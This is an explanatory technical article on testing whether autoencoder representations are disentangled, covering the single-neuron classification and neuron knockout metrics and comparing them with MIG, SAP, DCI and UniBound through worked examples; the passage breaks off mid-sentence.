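# Single-neuron classifiers and neuron knockout as tests of whether factors are aligned with individual neurons

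## What does it mean for a neuron to carry a factor?

A neural network represents an input, such as a photograph, internally as a list of numbers. The list is disentangled when each underlying property of the input, such as an object's colour or shape, has its own number. Disentanglement is useful mainly because it makes the list easier to interpret, since a person who wants to know what the network encoded about colour could look at one number and ignore the others.

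Establishing whether a particular network has this property is harder than the definition suggests, and researchers have proposed many competing measures. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (Mahon, Sha and Lukasiewicz, 2024; first released as a preprint in 2023) added two direct tests. Single-neuron classification measures how well a factor can be predicted from the single neuron that best matches it. Neuron knockout measures how much worse the prediction gets when that neuron is withheld and all the others are kept.

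### Factors, neurons and probes

Mahon and colleagues use the example of a collection of simple pictures containing blue squares, blue circles, yellow squares and yellow circles, all equally common. The pictures vary in colour and shape, each of which is a *factor*. The word is short for "factors of variation", which Bengio (2009) used in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* for aspects of the data that can vary separately and often independently.

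The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called its *representation* or code. Each position in the list is a *neuron*. To find out whether a code contains a factor, researchers freeze the network, run it on many pictures whose true colour and shape they know, and train a separate classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the factor from the code. If the probe predicts the factor accurately on new pictures, the code contains the factor in a form that this type of probe can use. A linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the numbers, while a small neural network can also use nonlinear combinations of them.

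*Mutual information* measures the same relation without a classifier. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity that comes from learning another, and its unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a factor g and a neuron z,

I(g; z) = Σ P(g, z) · log₂( P(g, z) / (P(g) · P(z)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Half of the pictures are blue, so colour amounts to exactly one bit. A neuron that outputs 0 for blue and 1 for yellow has one bit of mutual information with colour and none with shape. Suppose instead that the neuron is unreliable and gives the right output for only three pictures in four, whatever their colour. The two correct pairings then have probability 3/8 each and the two wrong ones 1/8 each, where unrelated quantities would give 1/4 throughout. The sum is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 − 0.25, or about 0.19 bits. So a neuron from which one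 can guess the colour 75% of the time holds less than a fifth of the information about it.

Neurons take continuous values, which complicates the estimate. Researchers usually sort the values into bins, but Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) warn in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins.

### The networks and the pictures

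Most of the networks in this literature are autoencoders. An autoencoder has two halves: an encoder that turns the picture into a short code, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from the code. Training adjusts both so that the rebuilt picture resembles the original, and it needs no labels for colour or shape. (Papers on autoencoders often call a neuron of the code a "latent dimension".)

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder gives each neuron a mean and a spread instead of a fixed number, and the decoder receives a random sample from the resulting distributions. Training penalises these distributions for differing from a fixed reference, typically a set of independent bell curves, one per neuron. The plain VAE imposes little other structure on the code, so several variants constrain it more strongly. The β-VAE increases the weight of the penalty, and FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise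 statistical dependence between neurons, in the hope that independent neurons will represent independent factors. Researchers then usually examine the list of means as the representation.

Testing such a network requires images whose factors are known exactly, and three datasets are often used. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains small images of a white two-dimensional shape. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) contains coloured renderings of a solid object in a room. MPI3D, from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (Gondal and colleagues, 2019), contains photographs of 3D-printed objects mounted on a robot arm inside a closed cage, and two simulated copies of the whole set at different levels of realism.

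| Image set | Images | Factors (number of values) |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 737,280 | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) |
| 3D Shapes | 480,000 | floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) |
| MPI3D | 1,036,800 per version | object colour (6), object shape (6), object size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two rotations of the arm (40 each) |

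The preprint by Mahon and colleagues gives the size of MPI3D as 103,680 images, which is a tenth of the true figure and probably a slip. Its list of the dataset's factors also omits background colour.

Each collection contains every combination of values, so no factor can be used to predict another. In ordinary data, factors are usually correlated. *Measuring Disentanglement* (Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of fruit. Type and colour are different factors, but bananas are mostly yellow, so any neuron that carries the type also carries some information about the colour.

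### Distributed and disentangled codes

The simplest code for the four kinds of picture would give each kind its own neuron. Such a *local* code soon needs too many neurons; 3D Shapes, for example, would require 480,000. In a *distributed* code, each input involves several neurons and each neuron helps represent many inputs. Two on-off neurons are enough for the four kinds of coloured shape. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) point out in *Representation Learning* that the number of inputs a distributed code can distinguish may grow exponentially with its size.

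A distributed code doesn't restrict what a single neuron responds to. A neuron's value might go up for both yellow and circles. A disentangled code is a distributed code in which colour and shape change the values of different neurons. Bengio and colleagues distinguished this aim from *invariance*. A network that discards colour in order to recognise shapes is invariant to colour, whereas a disentangled network keeps both and stores them separately. They preferred disentanglement because one often cannot know in advance which factors a later task will need.

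### Three properties under one name

"Disentangled" is now used for at least three properties, which Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) call modularity, compactness and explicitness in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*.

- **Modularity:** each neuron carries information about at most one factor.
- **Compactness:** each factor sits in one neuron or only a few.
- **Explicitness:** one can recover the value of the factor from the code by a simple rule, such as a linear one. Carbonneau and colleagues put it more loosely and ask only that the value be recoverable in full.

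Small codes for the coloured shapes show that a code can have some of these properties without the others. Let one neuron take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for blue square, blue circle, yellow square and yellow circle. This code is as compact as possible because each factor sits in a single neuron, but it is not modular because both factors share that neuron. Now take three neurons, two of which hold identical copies of colour while the third holds shape. This code is modular but less compact. Finally, suppose one neuron tracks colour and another tracks shape, but each is right only three times in four, with independent errors. This code is modular and compact but well short of explicit. Ridgeway and Mozer likewise note that their modularity score does not show whether a code represents each factor well.

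Papers use these terms differently. Eastwood and Williams independently arrived at the same three properties but named them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, so in some papers "disentanglement" means modularity alone. Authors also disagree about which properties disentanglement includes. According to Ridgeway and Mozer, Higgins and colleagues' early measure for the β-VAE covers only modularity, while Kim and Mnih's measure for FactorVAE also covers compactness. Julka and colleagues class both as measures of modularity and place the mutual information gap (the difference between the most informative neuron and the runner-up) in a separate group based on compactness. *How Not to Measure Disentanglement* likewise found that existing metrics reflect different characteristics.

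### The strong and the weak sense

Much of this disagreement is about how many neurons may carry a factor. In the weak sense of "disentangled", which is roughly modularity, each neuron carries one factor, but a whole group of neurons may carry the same factor. The strong sense adds compactness in its most extreme form, so that each factor has exactly one neuron and no two factors share it.

Mahon and colleagues trace the weak sense to Bengio's 2009 monograph, which on their reading requires only that each neuron represent a single factor, and they find the same wording in Higgins and colleagues and in Kim and Mnih. Researchers have been stricter in practice. The common metrics assign each factor to a single neuron, and so does *latent traversal*, in which a researcher varies one neuron, decodes the results and checks whether one recognisable thing changes in the picture. *Challenging Common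 Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) describes the shared intuition in the strong form, in which changing one factor changes one coordinate, and adds that this can be extended to groups. A few methods openly adopt the weak sense, including MTD, by Sha and Lukasiewicz, which uses labels during training to reserve a block of neurons for each factor.

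Mahon and colleagues mostly use the strong sense in their tests. They argue this partly because groups are hard to find, since a code of ten neurons has 1,023 possible groups, and partly because knowing what a group represents may not reveal what any one neuron in it represents. Ridgeway and Mozer reject compactness as a requirement, arguing that some factors, such as the angle of an object, fit more naturally into two neurons than one.

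### Everything present, nothing on an axis

A code can also hold every factor in full while no single neuron holds any of them. In the codes below, colour is 0 for blue and 1 for yellow, and shape is 0 for square and 1 for circle. The "separate" code has colour as its first neuron and shape as its second. The "diagonal" code has colour plus shape as its first neuron and colour minus shape as its second. In the "XOR" (exclusive or) code, the first neuron is 1 when the colour and shape values differ and 0 when they match, and the second neuron is shape.

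| Picture | Separate | Diagonal | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blue circle | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Yellow square | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Yellow circle | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |

When plotted, the four points of the separate code form an upright square, and those of the diagonal code form a larger square standing on one corner. The diagonal code still contains both factors, since half the sum of its two neurons gives the colour and half their difference gives the shape. But the first neuron alone doesn't distinguish blue circles from yellow squares, because both have the value 1, and the second doesn't distinguish the other two pictures. Each neuron in the diagonal code has half a bit of mutual information with colour and half a bit with shape.

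A linear probe on the whole code would score perfectly on this representation, because it can use any direction along which colour varies, even a diagonal one. A probe restricted to one neuron works only if that direction is the neuron's own axis, in which case the factor is called *axis-aligned*.

The XOR code hides colour more thoroughly. Neither neuron alone has any mutual information with colour, but the two together determine it completely. A linear probe fails even with both neurons, because no weighted sum of their activities separates blue from yellow. The probe must detect particular combinations of activities.

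Little in ordinary training rules out such mixtures, because a decoder can learn to undo a rotation as easily as it can learn to do without one. The penalty in a VAE doesn't rule them out either, since two independent bell curves of equal width form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Locatello and colleagues prove a more general result. Any set of two or more independent coordinates with a joint density can be remixed in infinitely many ways that lose no information, make every new coordinate depend on every old one, and leave the overall distribution unchanged. No method can tell the original from the remix using unlabelled pictures alone. Only a built-in bias in the model, matched to some structure in the data, can favour the axes. Locatello and colleagues accept that real cases may well supply both, so the theorem does not prove that training must fail, but it does mean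 that we have to check whether a trained model's factors align with its neurons.

### The reasoning behind the two tests

Suppose one neuron encodes colour completely and the other neurons carry no information about it. A probe trained to predict colour should then do as well with this neuron alone as with all the neurons, and no better than chance with this neuron removed. Mahon and colleagues test the first prediction with single-neuron classification and the second with neuron knockout. Both tests require first deciding which neuron belongs to which factor, and Mahon and colleagues assign a different neuron to each factor.

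The following table applies this to colour, with the first neuron assigned to it. Each entry is the best accuracy any probe could reach, and guessing gives 50%. The "duplicate" code has two copies of colour and one neuron for shape.

| Code | First neuron only | All neurons | All but the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Duplicate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diagonal | 75% | 100% | 75% |
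| XOR | 50% | 100% | 50% |

Only the separate code matches the reasoning in every column. The duplicate code would pass a test that used only the single neuron, even though colour can also be read from elsewhere. The XOR code would pass a test that measured only the damage from removing the neuron, even though the neuron on its own gives no information about colour.

Neither expectation rules out the neuron carrying other factors too. Suppose the neuron with values 0 to 3, which carries both colour and shape, is paired with a second neuron of pure noise. The result for colour would be perfect, with 100% accuracy from the first neuron alone and 50% without it. The problem appears in the result for shape. Because the first neuron is already assigned to colour, shape is assigned the noise neuron, and its accuracy is 50% from that neuron alone and 100% without it.

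## How does a classifier that sees one neuron test for alignment?

Single-neuron classification (SNC) needs a frozen network, a set of pictures and the true value of every factor in every picture. Mahon and colleagues carry it out in five steps:

1. Compute the mutual information of every factor with every neuron.
2. Match each factor to a neuron of its own, choosing the matches that give the largest total mutual information.
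3. Divide the range of the matched neuron's values into bins, one for each value the factor can take.
4. Treat the bin a picture falls into as a prediction of the factor's value, and count how often the prediction is right.
5. Rescale this accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

Averaging over the factors gives one score for the whole representation. The classifier is very simple, since it only finds the bin that contains a number and returns the answer attached to that bin. Mahon and colleagues describe the test as a way to quantify what latent traversals show visually.

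### Giving each factor its own neuron

The first step produces a table with a row for each factor and a column for each neuron. The obvious way to match them is to take the largest entry in each row, and the common metrics do this. But two rows can have their largest entry in the same column, as in this invented example (in bits):

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Colour | 0.1 | 0.9 |

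If each row is matched separately to the neuron with its largest entry, both factors go to neuron 2, and neuron 1 goes unused although it holds half a bit of information about size. One-to-one matching instead compares the totals of complete assignments. Matching size with neuron 1 and colour with neuron 2 gives 1.4 bits, while the reverse gives 0.7, so size goes to neuron 1 even though its largest entry is for neuron 2.

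In symbols, the matching is the function f from factors to neurons that maximises

Σ I(g; f(g)),

where the sum runs over all factors g and no two factors may have the same f(g). The code must therefore have at least as many neurons as there are factors. Six factors and ten neurons allow 151,200 different assignments, but the Kuhn–Munkres algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Roughly, it subtracts a penalty from each column where the largest entries collide, and adjusts the penalties until every factor can take one of the largest remaining entries in its row without a collision. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 on neuron 2 is enough. The entries in that column become 0.4 for size and 0.7 for colour, so size now has its largest entry under neuron 1.

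Collisions like this happen in trained models. When Mahon and colleagues trained a β-TCVAE on 3D Shapes, size and object colour both had their highest mutual information with neuron 2. One-to-one matching assigned neuron 2 to colour and neuron 1 to size. The preprint shows more collisions in several models and all three image sets. Mahon and colleagues say they are frequent, but show only selected examples and don't give a count.

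The matching has to be one-to-one because otherwise a neuron that mixes two factors could score well for both. If colour and shape could both use the earlier neuron, which has values 0 to 3 for the four kinds of coloured shape, two bins would be enough to predict colour perfectly and shape with up to 75% accuracy. After correction for chance, the average score could reach 0.75, even though the code puts both factors into one neuron. With one-to-one matching, only one factor can use this neuron, and the other factor's score shows whether a second neuron carries it.

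Adding up raw bits, however, tends to favor factors with more possible values. In dSprites, a neuron can carry up to log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, about orientation, but at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, about shape. If both factors have the same best neuron, it will tend to be assigned to orientation, even when it predicts shape better. The preprint may contain examples of this. In both the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE on dSprites, two factors had the same best neuron. If the numbering in the diagrams follows the preprint's own list of factors, they were orientation and shape, and the neuron was assigned to orientation both times.

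Dividing each entry by the factor's total uncertainty would remove this advantage. Mahon and colleagues also allow measures other than mutual information, such as R², the share of one quantity's variation that a straight-line fit to another accounts for.

### Correcting for chance

An accuracy of 50% is worthless if the choice is between blue and yellow, but impressive if it is between 40 orientations. SNC corrects for this with the formula

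SNC = max(0, (a − r) / (1 − r)),

where a is the accuracy and r is the accuracy one would expect by chance. If p₁, p₂, … are the fractions of pictures with each value of the factor, then

r = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².

Here r is the expected accuracy of random guessing that picks each value as often as it occurs. With K equally common values, r is 1/K. An accuracy of 50% gives an SNC of 0 for two colours, 0.25 for three shapes and about 0.49 for 40 orientations. The maximum in the formula sets any result worse than chance to 0.

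The formula for r in the preprint by Mahon and colleagues has its indices swapped. In the sums, i runs over the K values and j over the N pictures, but inside them i refers to a picture and j to a value. Read literally, r would be at most K/N², which is practically zero for hundreds of thousands of pictures, so there would be almost no correction. With the indices exchanged, the formula gives the sum of squared frequencies. This matches the preprint's appendix, where an accuracy of 75% on a balanced two-valued factor becomes a score of 0.5.

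Even the corrected formula doesn't always give 0 to a classifier that ignores its input. Suppose 90% of the pictures are blue and 10% are yellow. Then r is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A classifier that always answers "blue" is right 90% of the time and scores 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. A neuron could score nearly as high without carrying any information about colour, because almost all its values fall into the bin for blue.

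Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two sets of labels, avoids the problem by multiplying each value's true frequency by how often the classifier predicts it. A classifier that always gives the same answer then scores exactly 0. The problem doesn't arise in the full dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D collections, where all values of a factor are equally common, but it could matter a lot in ordinary data.

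### A case where older scores fall and SNC rises

Three older scores are useful for comparison:

- The **mutual information gap** (MIG) takes a factor's mutual information with its most informative neuron and subtracts its mutual information with the runner-up. The usual version also divides by the factor's total uncertainty, which is 1 bit in the example below.
- **Separated attribute predictability** (SAP) takes the same kind of difference but uses R² instead of mutual information.
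- **DCI**, by Eastwood and Williams, trains a classifier on all the neurons and works out how important each neuron is for predicting each factor. Its three parts, disentanglement (D), completeness (C) and informativeness (I), correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness.

Mahon and colleagues compare these scores with SNC on two imperfect codes for the coloured shapes. In both codes, neuron 1 outputs 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for the other two kinds of picture. It therefore predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy each. The codes differ in neuron 2, which is pure noise in code A but in code B predicts shape with 70% accuracy and has no relation to colour.

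Code B seems closer to the goal of having colour in neuron 1 and shape in neuron 2, because the only change it needs is for neuron 1 to lose shape. Code A needs that change too, but neuron 2 would also have to gain shape.

The SNC scores are consistent with this. In code A, one factor is matched to neuron 1 and scores (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5, while the other is matched to the noise neuron and scores 0, so the average is 0.25. The two possible matchings tie, so the average is the same either way, but the separate scores for colour and shape are arbitrary. In code B, matching colour to neuron 1 and shape to neuron 2 gives the largest total. Colour scores 0.5, shape scores (0.7 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.4, and the average rises to 0.45.

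MIG, by contrast, is lower for code B than for code A. Neuron 1 has 0.189 bits of mutual information with each factor. In code A, the next most informative neuron has none, so the gap is 0.189 for both factors. In code B, neuron 2 has 0.119 bits about shape, which reduces the gap for shape to 0.070 and the average to 0.129. SAP is also lower for code B if one uses accuracy as a rough substitute for R², as Mahon and colleagues do. Its gap for shape falls from 0.25 (0.75 − 0.5) to 0.05 (0.75 − 0.7).

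| Average over colour and shape | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| SNC | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| MIG | 0.189 | 0.129 |
| SAP | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Mean of D and C | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The last row measures a neuron's importance by mutual information. Mahon and colleagues also tried two other measures, and the mean of D and C fell with all three. But with mutual information, D rises from 0 to 0.24, because code B has a neuron that matters only for shape, while C falls from 1 to 0.40, because shape now depends on two neurons. So the example is an objection to MIG, SAP and completeness, and the disentanglement part of DCI gets the comparison right.

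MIG fails here only because of how it matches neurons to factors. Suppose we first match each factor to its own neuron, then subtract the best score among the other neurons from the matched neuron's score. In code A, shape is matched to the noise neuron, so its gap is 0 − 0.189 = −0.189. In code B, its gap is 0.119 − 0.189 = −0.070. The gap for colour is 0.189 in both codes, so the average rises from 0 to about 0.06. Ordinary MIG does not reflect this improvement because it uses neuron 1 for shape in both codes, so any information about shape in neuron 2 counts against the code.

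MIG should arguably fall when a second neuron starts to carry a factor, since the code has become less compact. But code A's higher score depended on colour and shape sharing a neuron, which is undesirable in a disentangled code.

Researchers who don't require compactness can avoid the issue. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) allows several neurons to carry the same factor, and scores each active neuron by how strongly it favours one factor over the rest. Neuron 1 gets the worst possible score for two factors because it divides its information equally between colour and shape, while neuron 2 in code B is informative only about shape. This kind of score would therefore also rise from A to B if the noise neuron is excluded as inactive. The paper doesn't present the score as a gold standard and warns that it could work poorly for some relationships, such as spiral-shaped ones.

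*How Not to Measure Disentanglement* also found fault with the older metrics, concluding that they do not guarantee high scores for disentangled representations and low scores for entangled ones. Carbonneau and colleagues complained that little was known about the metrics' implicit assumptions. SNC also makes assumptions, some of which become visible when the factors lie diagonally across the neurons.

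### What happens to a rotated code

The diagonal code from earlier has the neurons g₀ + g₁ and g₀ − g₁, where g₀ is the colour (0 for blue, 1 for yellow) and g₁ is the shape (0 for square, 1 for circle). A linear probe on both neurons recovers both factors perfectly.

A classifier that has only the first neuron can identify the colour of half the pictures, but must guess for the blue circles and yellow squares, which share the value 1. Its accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%, or 0.5 after correcting for chance. The result is the same for colour with the second neuron, and for shape with either neuron. SNC for the whole code is therefore 0.5, while the linear probe scores 1.

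The two scores differ only because the factors are not axis-aligned. Mahon and colleagues contrast SNC in the same way with Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score, which fits a linear classifier to all the neurons and so doesn't require a factor to lie along an axis.

A score of 0.5 may still seem generous for a code in which each neuron mixes the two factors equally. MIG and SAP would both give 0, because the two neurons are equally informative about each factor. The SNC is this high mainly because colour and shape have only two values each. If each factor has K equally common values, numbered from 0, the sum g₀ + g₁ can take 2K − 1 different values. For each of these, the best guess about g₀ is right for exactly one of the K² combinations of g₀ and g₁. The best possible accuracy from this neuron is therefore

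(2K − 1) / K².

With K = 2 this is the 75% found above. With K = 10, as for the wall and object colours in 3D Shapes, it is 19%, or 0.10 after correction for chance. The rotation is the same in both cases, and a linear probe on both neurons would still be perfect. So an SNC of 0.5 on a two-valued factor can reflect the same degree of misalignment as an SNC of 0.1 on a ten-valued factor. Correction for chance makes the end points of the scale comparable, but not necessarily the values in between.

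The rotated code also shows that mutual information and accuracy can rank neurons differently. Each of its neurons has 0.5 bits of mutual information with colour, whereas neuron 1 in codes A and B has only 0.19 bits, yet all of them predict colour with 75% accuracy. Each rotated neuron determines colour completely for half of the pictures and gives no information about it for the rest, which leaves less uncertainty on average than neuron 1's moderate reliability on every picture.

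Suppose a network has one neuron of the rotated kind and another that gives the right colour four times out of five, whatever the picture. The second neuron has about 0.28 bits of mutual information with colour. If no other factor were involved, the matching step would assign the rotated neuron to colour, although the second neuron is more accurate. SNC therefore doesn't always measure the accuracy of the neuron that best predicts a factor, even when factors don't compete for neurons.

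### What the bins can and cannot read

The calculations so far assumed the best possible classifier for the neuron's values. The actual test divides those values into bins, but the preprint by Mahon and colleagues does not specify which answer belongs to each bin or where the boundaries between bins lie.

The paper describes the prediction only as the "bin index after alignment". This could mean that the bins are numbered from low to high once the factor is assigned a neuron, or that the researchers also match the bins to the factor's values. The difference matters even for the rotated code, whose second neuron has low values for circles and high values for squares. If the lower bin must stand for 0, the value for squares, and the boundary lies just above the neuron's lowest value, the prediction is right for only 25% of the pictures and the score is 0. Swapping the labels of the two bins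 raises the accuracy to 75%.

Matching the bins to the values is the more sensible reading. Shapes have no natural order, and Mahon and colleagues call the numbering arbitrary. With fixed labels, renumbering the shapes would change the score even if the network stayed the same.

The bin boundaries matter too. Suppose a neuron represents the six sizes in dSprites without error and in the right order, but with uneven spacing, so that its values are 0, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15. The boundaries can be chosen so that the bins have equal width or so that each bin holds the same number of pictures. With six bins of equal width, each 2.5 wide, the three smallest sizes all land in the first bin and two other bins stay empty.

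| How the bins work | Accuracy | SNC |
|---|---|---|
| Equal width, numbered from low to high | 33% | 0.2 |
| Equal width, labels matched to the sizes | 67% | 0.6 |
| Equal number of pictures in each bin | 100% | 1.0 |

So a neuron that determines size completely could score anything from 0.2 to 1, depending on a choice that the preprint doesn't state. The 2024 journal version by Mahon and colleagues links to code for reproducing the results, and researchers should check that they use the same rule before comparing their scores with the published ones. Bins with equal numbers of pictures aren't always better. If a factor's values are not equally common, such bins must put some pictures with different values together, even if the neuron separates the values cleanly.

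Bins can handle values that are out of order if any bin can take any label. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for squares, 1 for hearts and 2 for ellipses, while the dataset numbers the shapes in the order square, ellipse, heart. Three bins with suitable labels identify the shape perfectly, but R² would be only 0.25 because it measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between the neuron's output and the numbering. In this respect SNC is less restrictive than SAP with R².

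But the method gives each value of the factor only one bin, so it fails if a value occupies two separate stretches of the neuron's range. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 for every yellow picture, 0 for half of the blue pictures and 2 for the other half. Its output determines the colour, so the two have a full bit of mutual information. Yet any boundary between two bins leaves at least half of the blue pictures on the same side as the yellow ones. The best accuracy is therefore 75%, and SNC is 0.5, the same as for the rotated code, even though a single neuron encodes the factor here. Adding a third bin and letting two bins stand for blue would solve the problem, as would training a small neural network on the one neuron.

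The full probe used by Mahon and colleagues is a neural network with a hidden layer of 256 units. It has access to more neurons than SNC and is also a more flexible classifier. If it scores much higher, the information SNC misses may be in other neurons, or it may be in the matched neuron in a form that the bins can't capture. Training the same kind of network on the matched neuron alone would distinguish these explanations.

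## What does removing that neuron add?

Even a perfect SNC leaves open whether the other neurons carry the factor too. To check this, Mahon and colleagues borrowed an idea from genetics. In a gene knockout experiment, researchers disable a gene and measure how much of some function the organism loses. Neuron knockout (NK) applies this to the matched neuron. For a factor g with matched neuron z,

NK = (accuracy of a probe on all neurons) − (accuracy of a new probe on all neurons except z).

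Both probes are neural networks of the same design. A higher NK is better, because removing a factor's neuron from a disentangled code should also remove the information about that factor.

In one β-VAE that Mahon and colleagues trained on dSprites, removing the matched neuron reduced accuracy much more for horizontal position than for shape. The full probe identified horizontal position in 89.6% of pictures, and the probe without the matched neuron did so in 17.6%, so NK was 72 percentage points. For shape, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 98.9%, because the other neurons also contained almost all the information a probe needed to recognise it.

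### Why the second probe has to be new

Keeping the full probe and setting the matched neuron to 0 would take less compute, but the result for the same code would then depend on which neurons the probe happened to use. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 both encode the colour, with 0 for blue and 1 for yellow. A probe that uses only neuron 1 is always right, but if neuron 1 is set to 0, it outputs "blue" for every picture and its accuracy falls to 50%. A probe that uses only neuron 2 is also always right, and its accuracy stays at 100% when neuron 1 is set to 0.

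A new probe trained without neuron 1 learns to use the copy and scores 100%, so NK is 0 regardless of which neuron the full probe relied on. Because the probe is retrained, NK tests what information remains available in the code, whereas deleting neurons inside a running network tests what the unchanged later layers can still do.

### Information that only a group of neurons holds

Retraining also lets the probe learn combinations of neurons that were unnecessary for the full probe. For example, a code might store the colour in neuron 1, a random bit r in neuron 2, and r XOR colour (1 when r and the colour value differ) in neuron 3.

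| Picture | Neuron 1 (colour) | Neuron 2 (r) | Neuron 3 (r XOR colour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally common. As in the earlier XOR code, the picture is blue when neurons 2 and 3 match and yellow when they differ, so the two neurons together determine the colour, but neither alone predicts it better than chance.

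Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, compare this kind of dependence to an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter conveys the message alone. They call this *synergy* and contrast it with *redundancy*, where both letters contain the same unencrypted message. In the code above, neurons 2 and 3 are synergistic with each other, and as a pair they are redundant with neuron 1.

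The bit r can be the shape instead of noise, which gives the XOR code from earlier with a colour neuron added. Colour and shape then each have a perfect neuron of their own, and each can also be computed from the other two neurons.

Measures that look at neurons one at a time miss the second route to colour. MIG gives a perfect score of 1 − 0 = 1, and SAP, which uses R², has the same problem. DCI uses all the neurons at once, often with a classifier built from decision trees, which could in principle represent XOR. But a tree can separate blue from yellow with a single split on neuron 1, so it would give the other neurons no importance, and colour would appear to be encoded only in neuron 1.

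Without neuron 1, the probe has to use the other two neurons, but a linear probe can't decode the XOR from them. Logistic regression, a common way of training a linear probe, gives both neurons a weight of 0 here, so its predictions are no better than guessing.

A network with one hidden layer of two units can solve the problem. The first unit outputs the sum of neurons 2 and 3, and the second outputs the amount by which this sum exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives 0 when the neurons match and 1 when they differ. The new probe can therefore reach 100%, the same as the full probe, so NK for colour is 0 although SNC is 1.

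A plain duplicate of the colour neuron gives the same pair of scores, but is much easier to detect. MIG is 0 because the best and second-best neurons are equally informative. A linear probe can also read the copy directly. The next table compares the two codes with a clean one, in which neuron 1 holds the colour and neurons 2 and 3 are noise. In the duplicate code, neuron 2 is the copy and neuron 3 is noise.

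| Score for colour | Clean | Duplicate | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| NK with logistic regression | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| NK with a hidden layer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The highest possible NK here is 0.5, because guessing between two colours is right half the time. Only the last row separates the clean code from both of the others, but it doesn't separate the duplicate code from the XOR code. Telling those two apart also requires MIG or a linear probe.

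The complaint about comparing single neurons was not new. Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, gave the example of a code that holds every factor in its own neuron and also contains a rotated copy of all of them. If there are many factors, a single neuron of the copy may reveal very little about any one of them, although the copy as a whole contains them all. (A linear probe would catch this case, since it can undo a rotation.)

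Their remedy was to compare each neuron with all the others taken together. They wanted to measure a neuron's *unique* information about a factor, meaning what it holds and the rest of the code doesn't. Researchers have no agreed formula for this, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to the wider problem. Tokui and Sato instead calculate a lower limit from ordinary mutual information. For a factor g and a neuron z, it is

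max(0, I(g; z) − I(g; all the other neurons)).

The UniBound score takes the largest value any neuron has for each factor, divides it by the factor's total uncertainty, and averages the resulting ratios over the factors. For colour, this ratio is 1 in the clean code and 0 in both the duplicate and XOR codes, which agrees with NK.

But the two scores can disagree, because NK measures how much accuracy the whole code loses without a neuron rather than how informative that neuron is alone. In the original XOR code, which had no separate colour neuron, neither neuron alone is informative about colour, so UniBound is 0. Yet removing either one lowers the probe's accuracy by 50 points, the largest possible drop.

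In the three-neuron XOR code, any two neurons are statistically independent, yet any two determine the third. Mahon and colleagues say that recent training methods still treat pairwise independence as independence of the whole code. This doesn't seem fair to FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, which are designed to minimise *total correlation*, the sum of the neurons' separate uncertainties minus the uncertainty of the whole code. Each neuron here has one bit of uncertainty, and the four equally likely combinations have two bits, so the total correlation is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. Both methods would therefore penalise this code, provided they estimate total correlation well.

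### Empty codes and reserved neurons

NK is the accuracy of the full probe minus the accuracy of the probe without the matched neuron. Without the subtraction, the only criterion would be low accuracy without the matched neuron, and a code of pure noise would be ideal. No probe can predict anything from pure noise, so both probes are at chance and NK is about 0.

Something close to an empty code turned up in the experiments by Mahon and colleagues. They trained PartedVAE, a variational autoencoder that can use some labels, five times on dSprites in its semi-supervised form. In one run the full probe identified 3.14% of the horizontal positions and 33.4% of the shapes. Guessing would give 3.13% and 33.3%. (The accuracies printed for the knocked-out probe in that run exactly repeat those of the run before, probably by mistake, so one can't calculate its NK.)

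Earlier researchers had tested whether a factor leaked into the wrong part of a code, but they knew in advance which part was meant to hold it. In *Disentangling factors of variation in deep representations using adversarial training*, Mathieu, Zhao and colleagues (2016) trained a network to produce two codes for each picture, one for the identity of the person or object and one for everything else. They then trained a classifier with 256 hidden units to predict the identity from each code separately. On photographs of 28 people's faces, it was wrong 0.08% of the time with the identity code and 96.4% with the other, the same error rate as guessing. On a set of cartoon characters, where it predicted features such as hair and armour, the error rates were 5.2% and 59.8%, against 60.7% for guessing.

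Sha and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Multi-type Disentanglement without Adversarial Training*, did something similar with text. Their method, MTD, splits the code of a sentence into a vector for each property of style, such as sentiment or tense, and a vector for the content. They used logistic regression to predict the style from each part and from both together:
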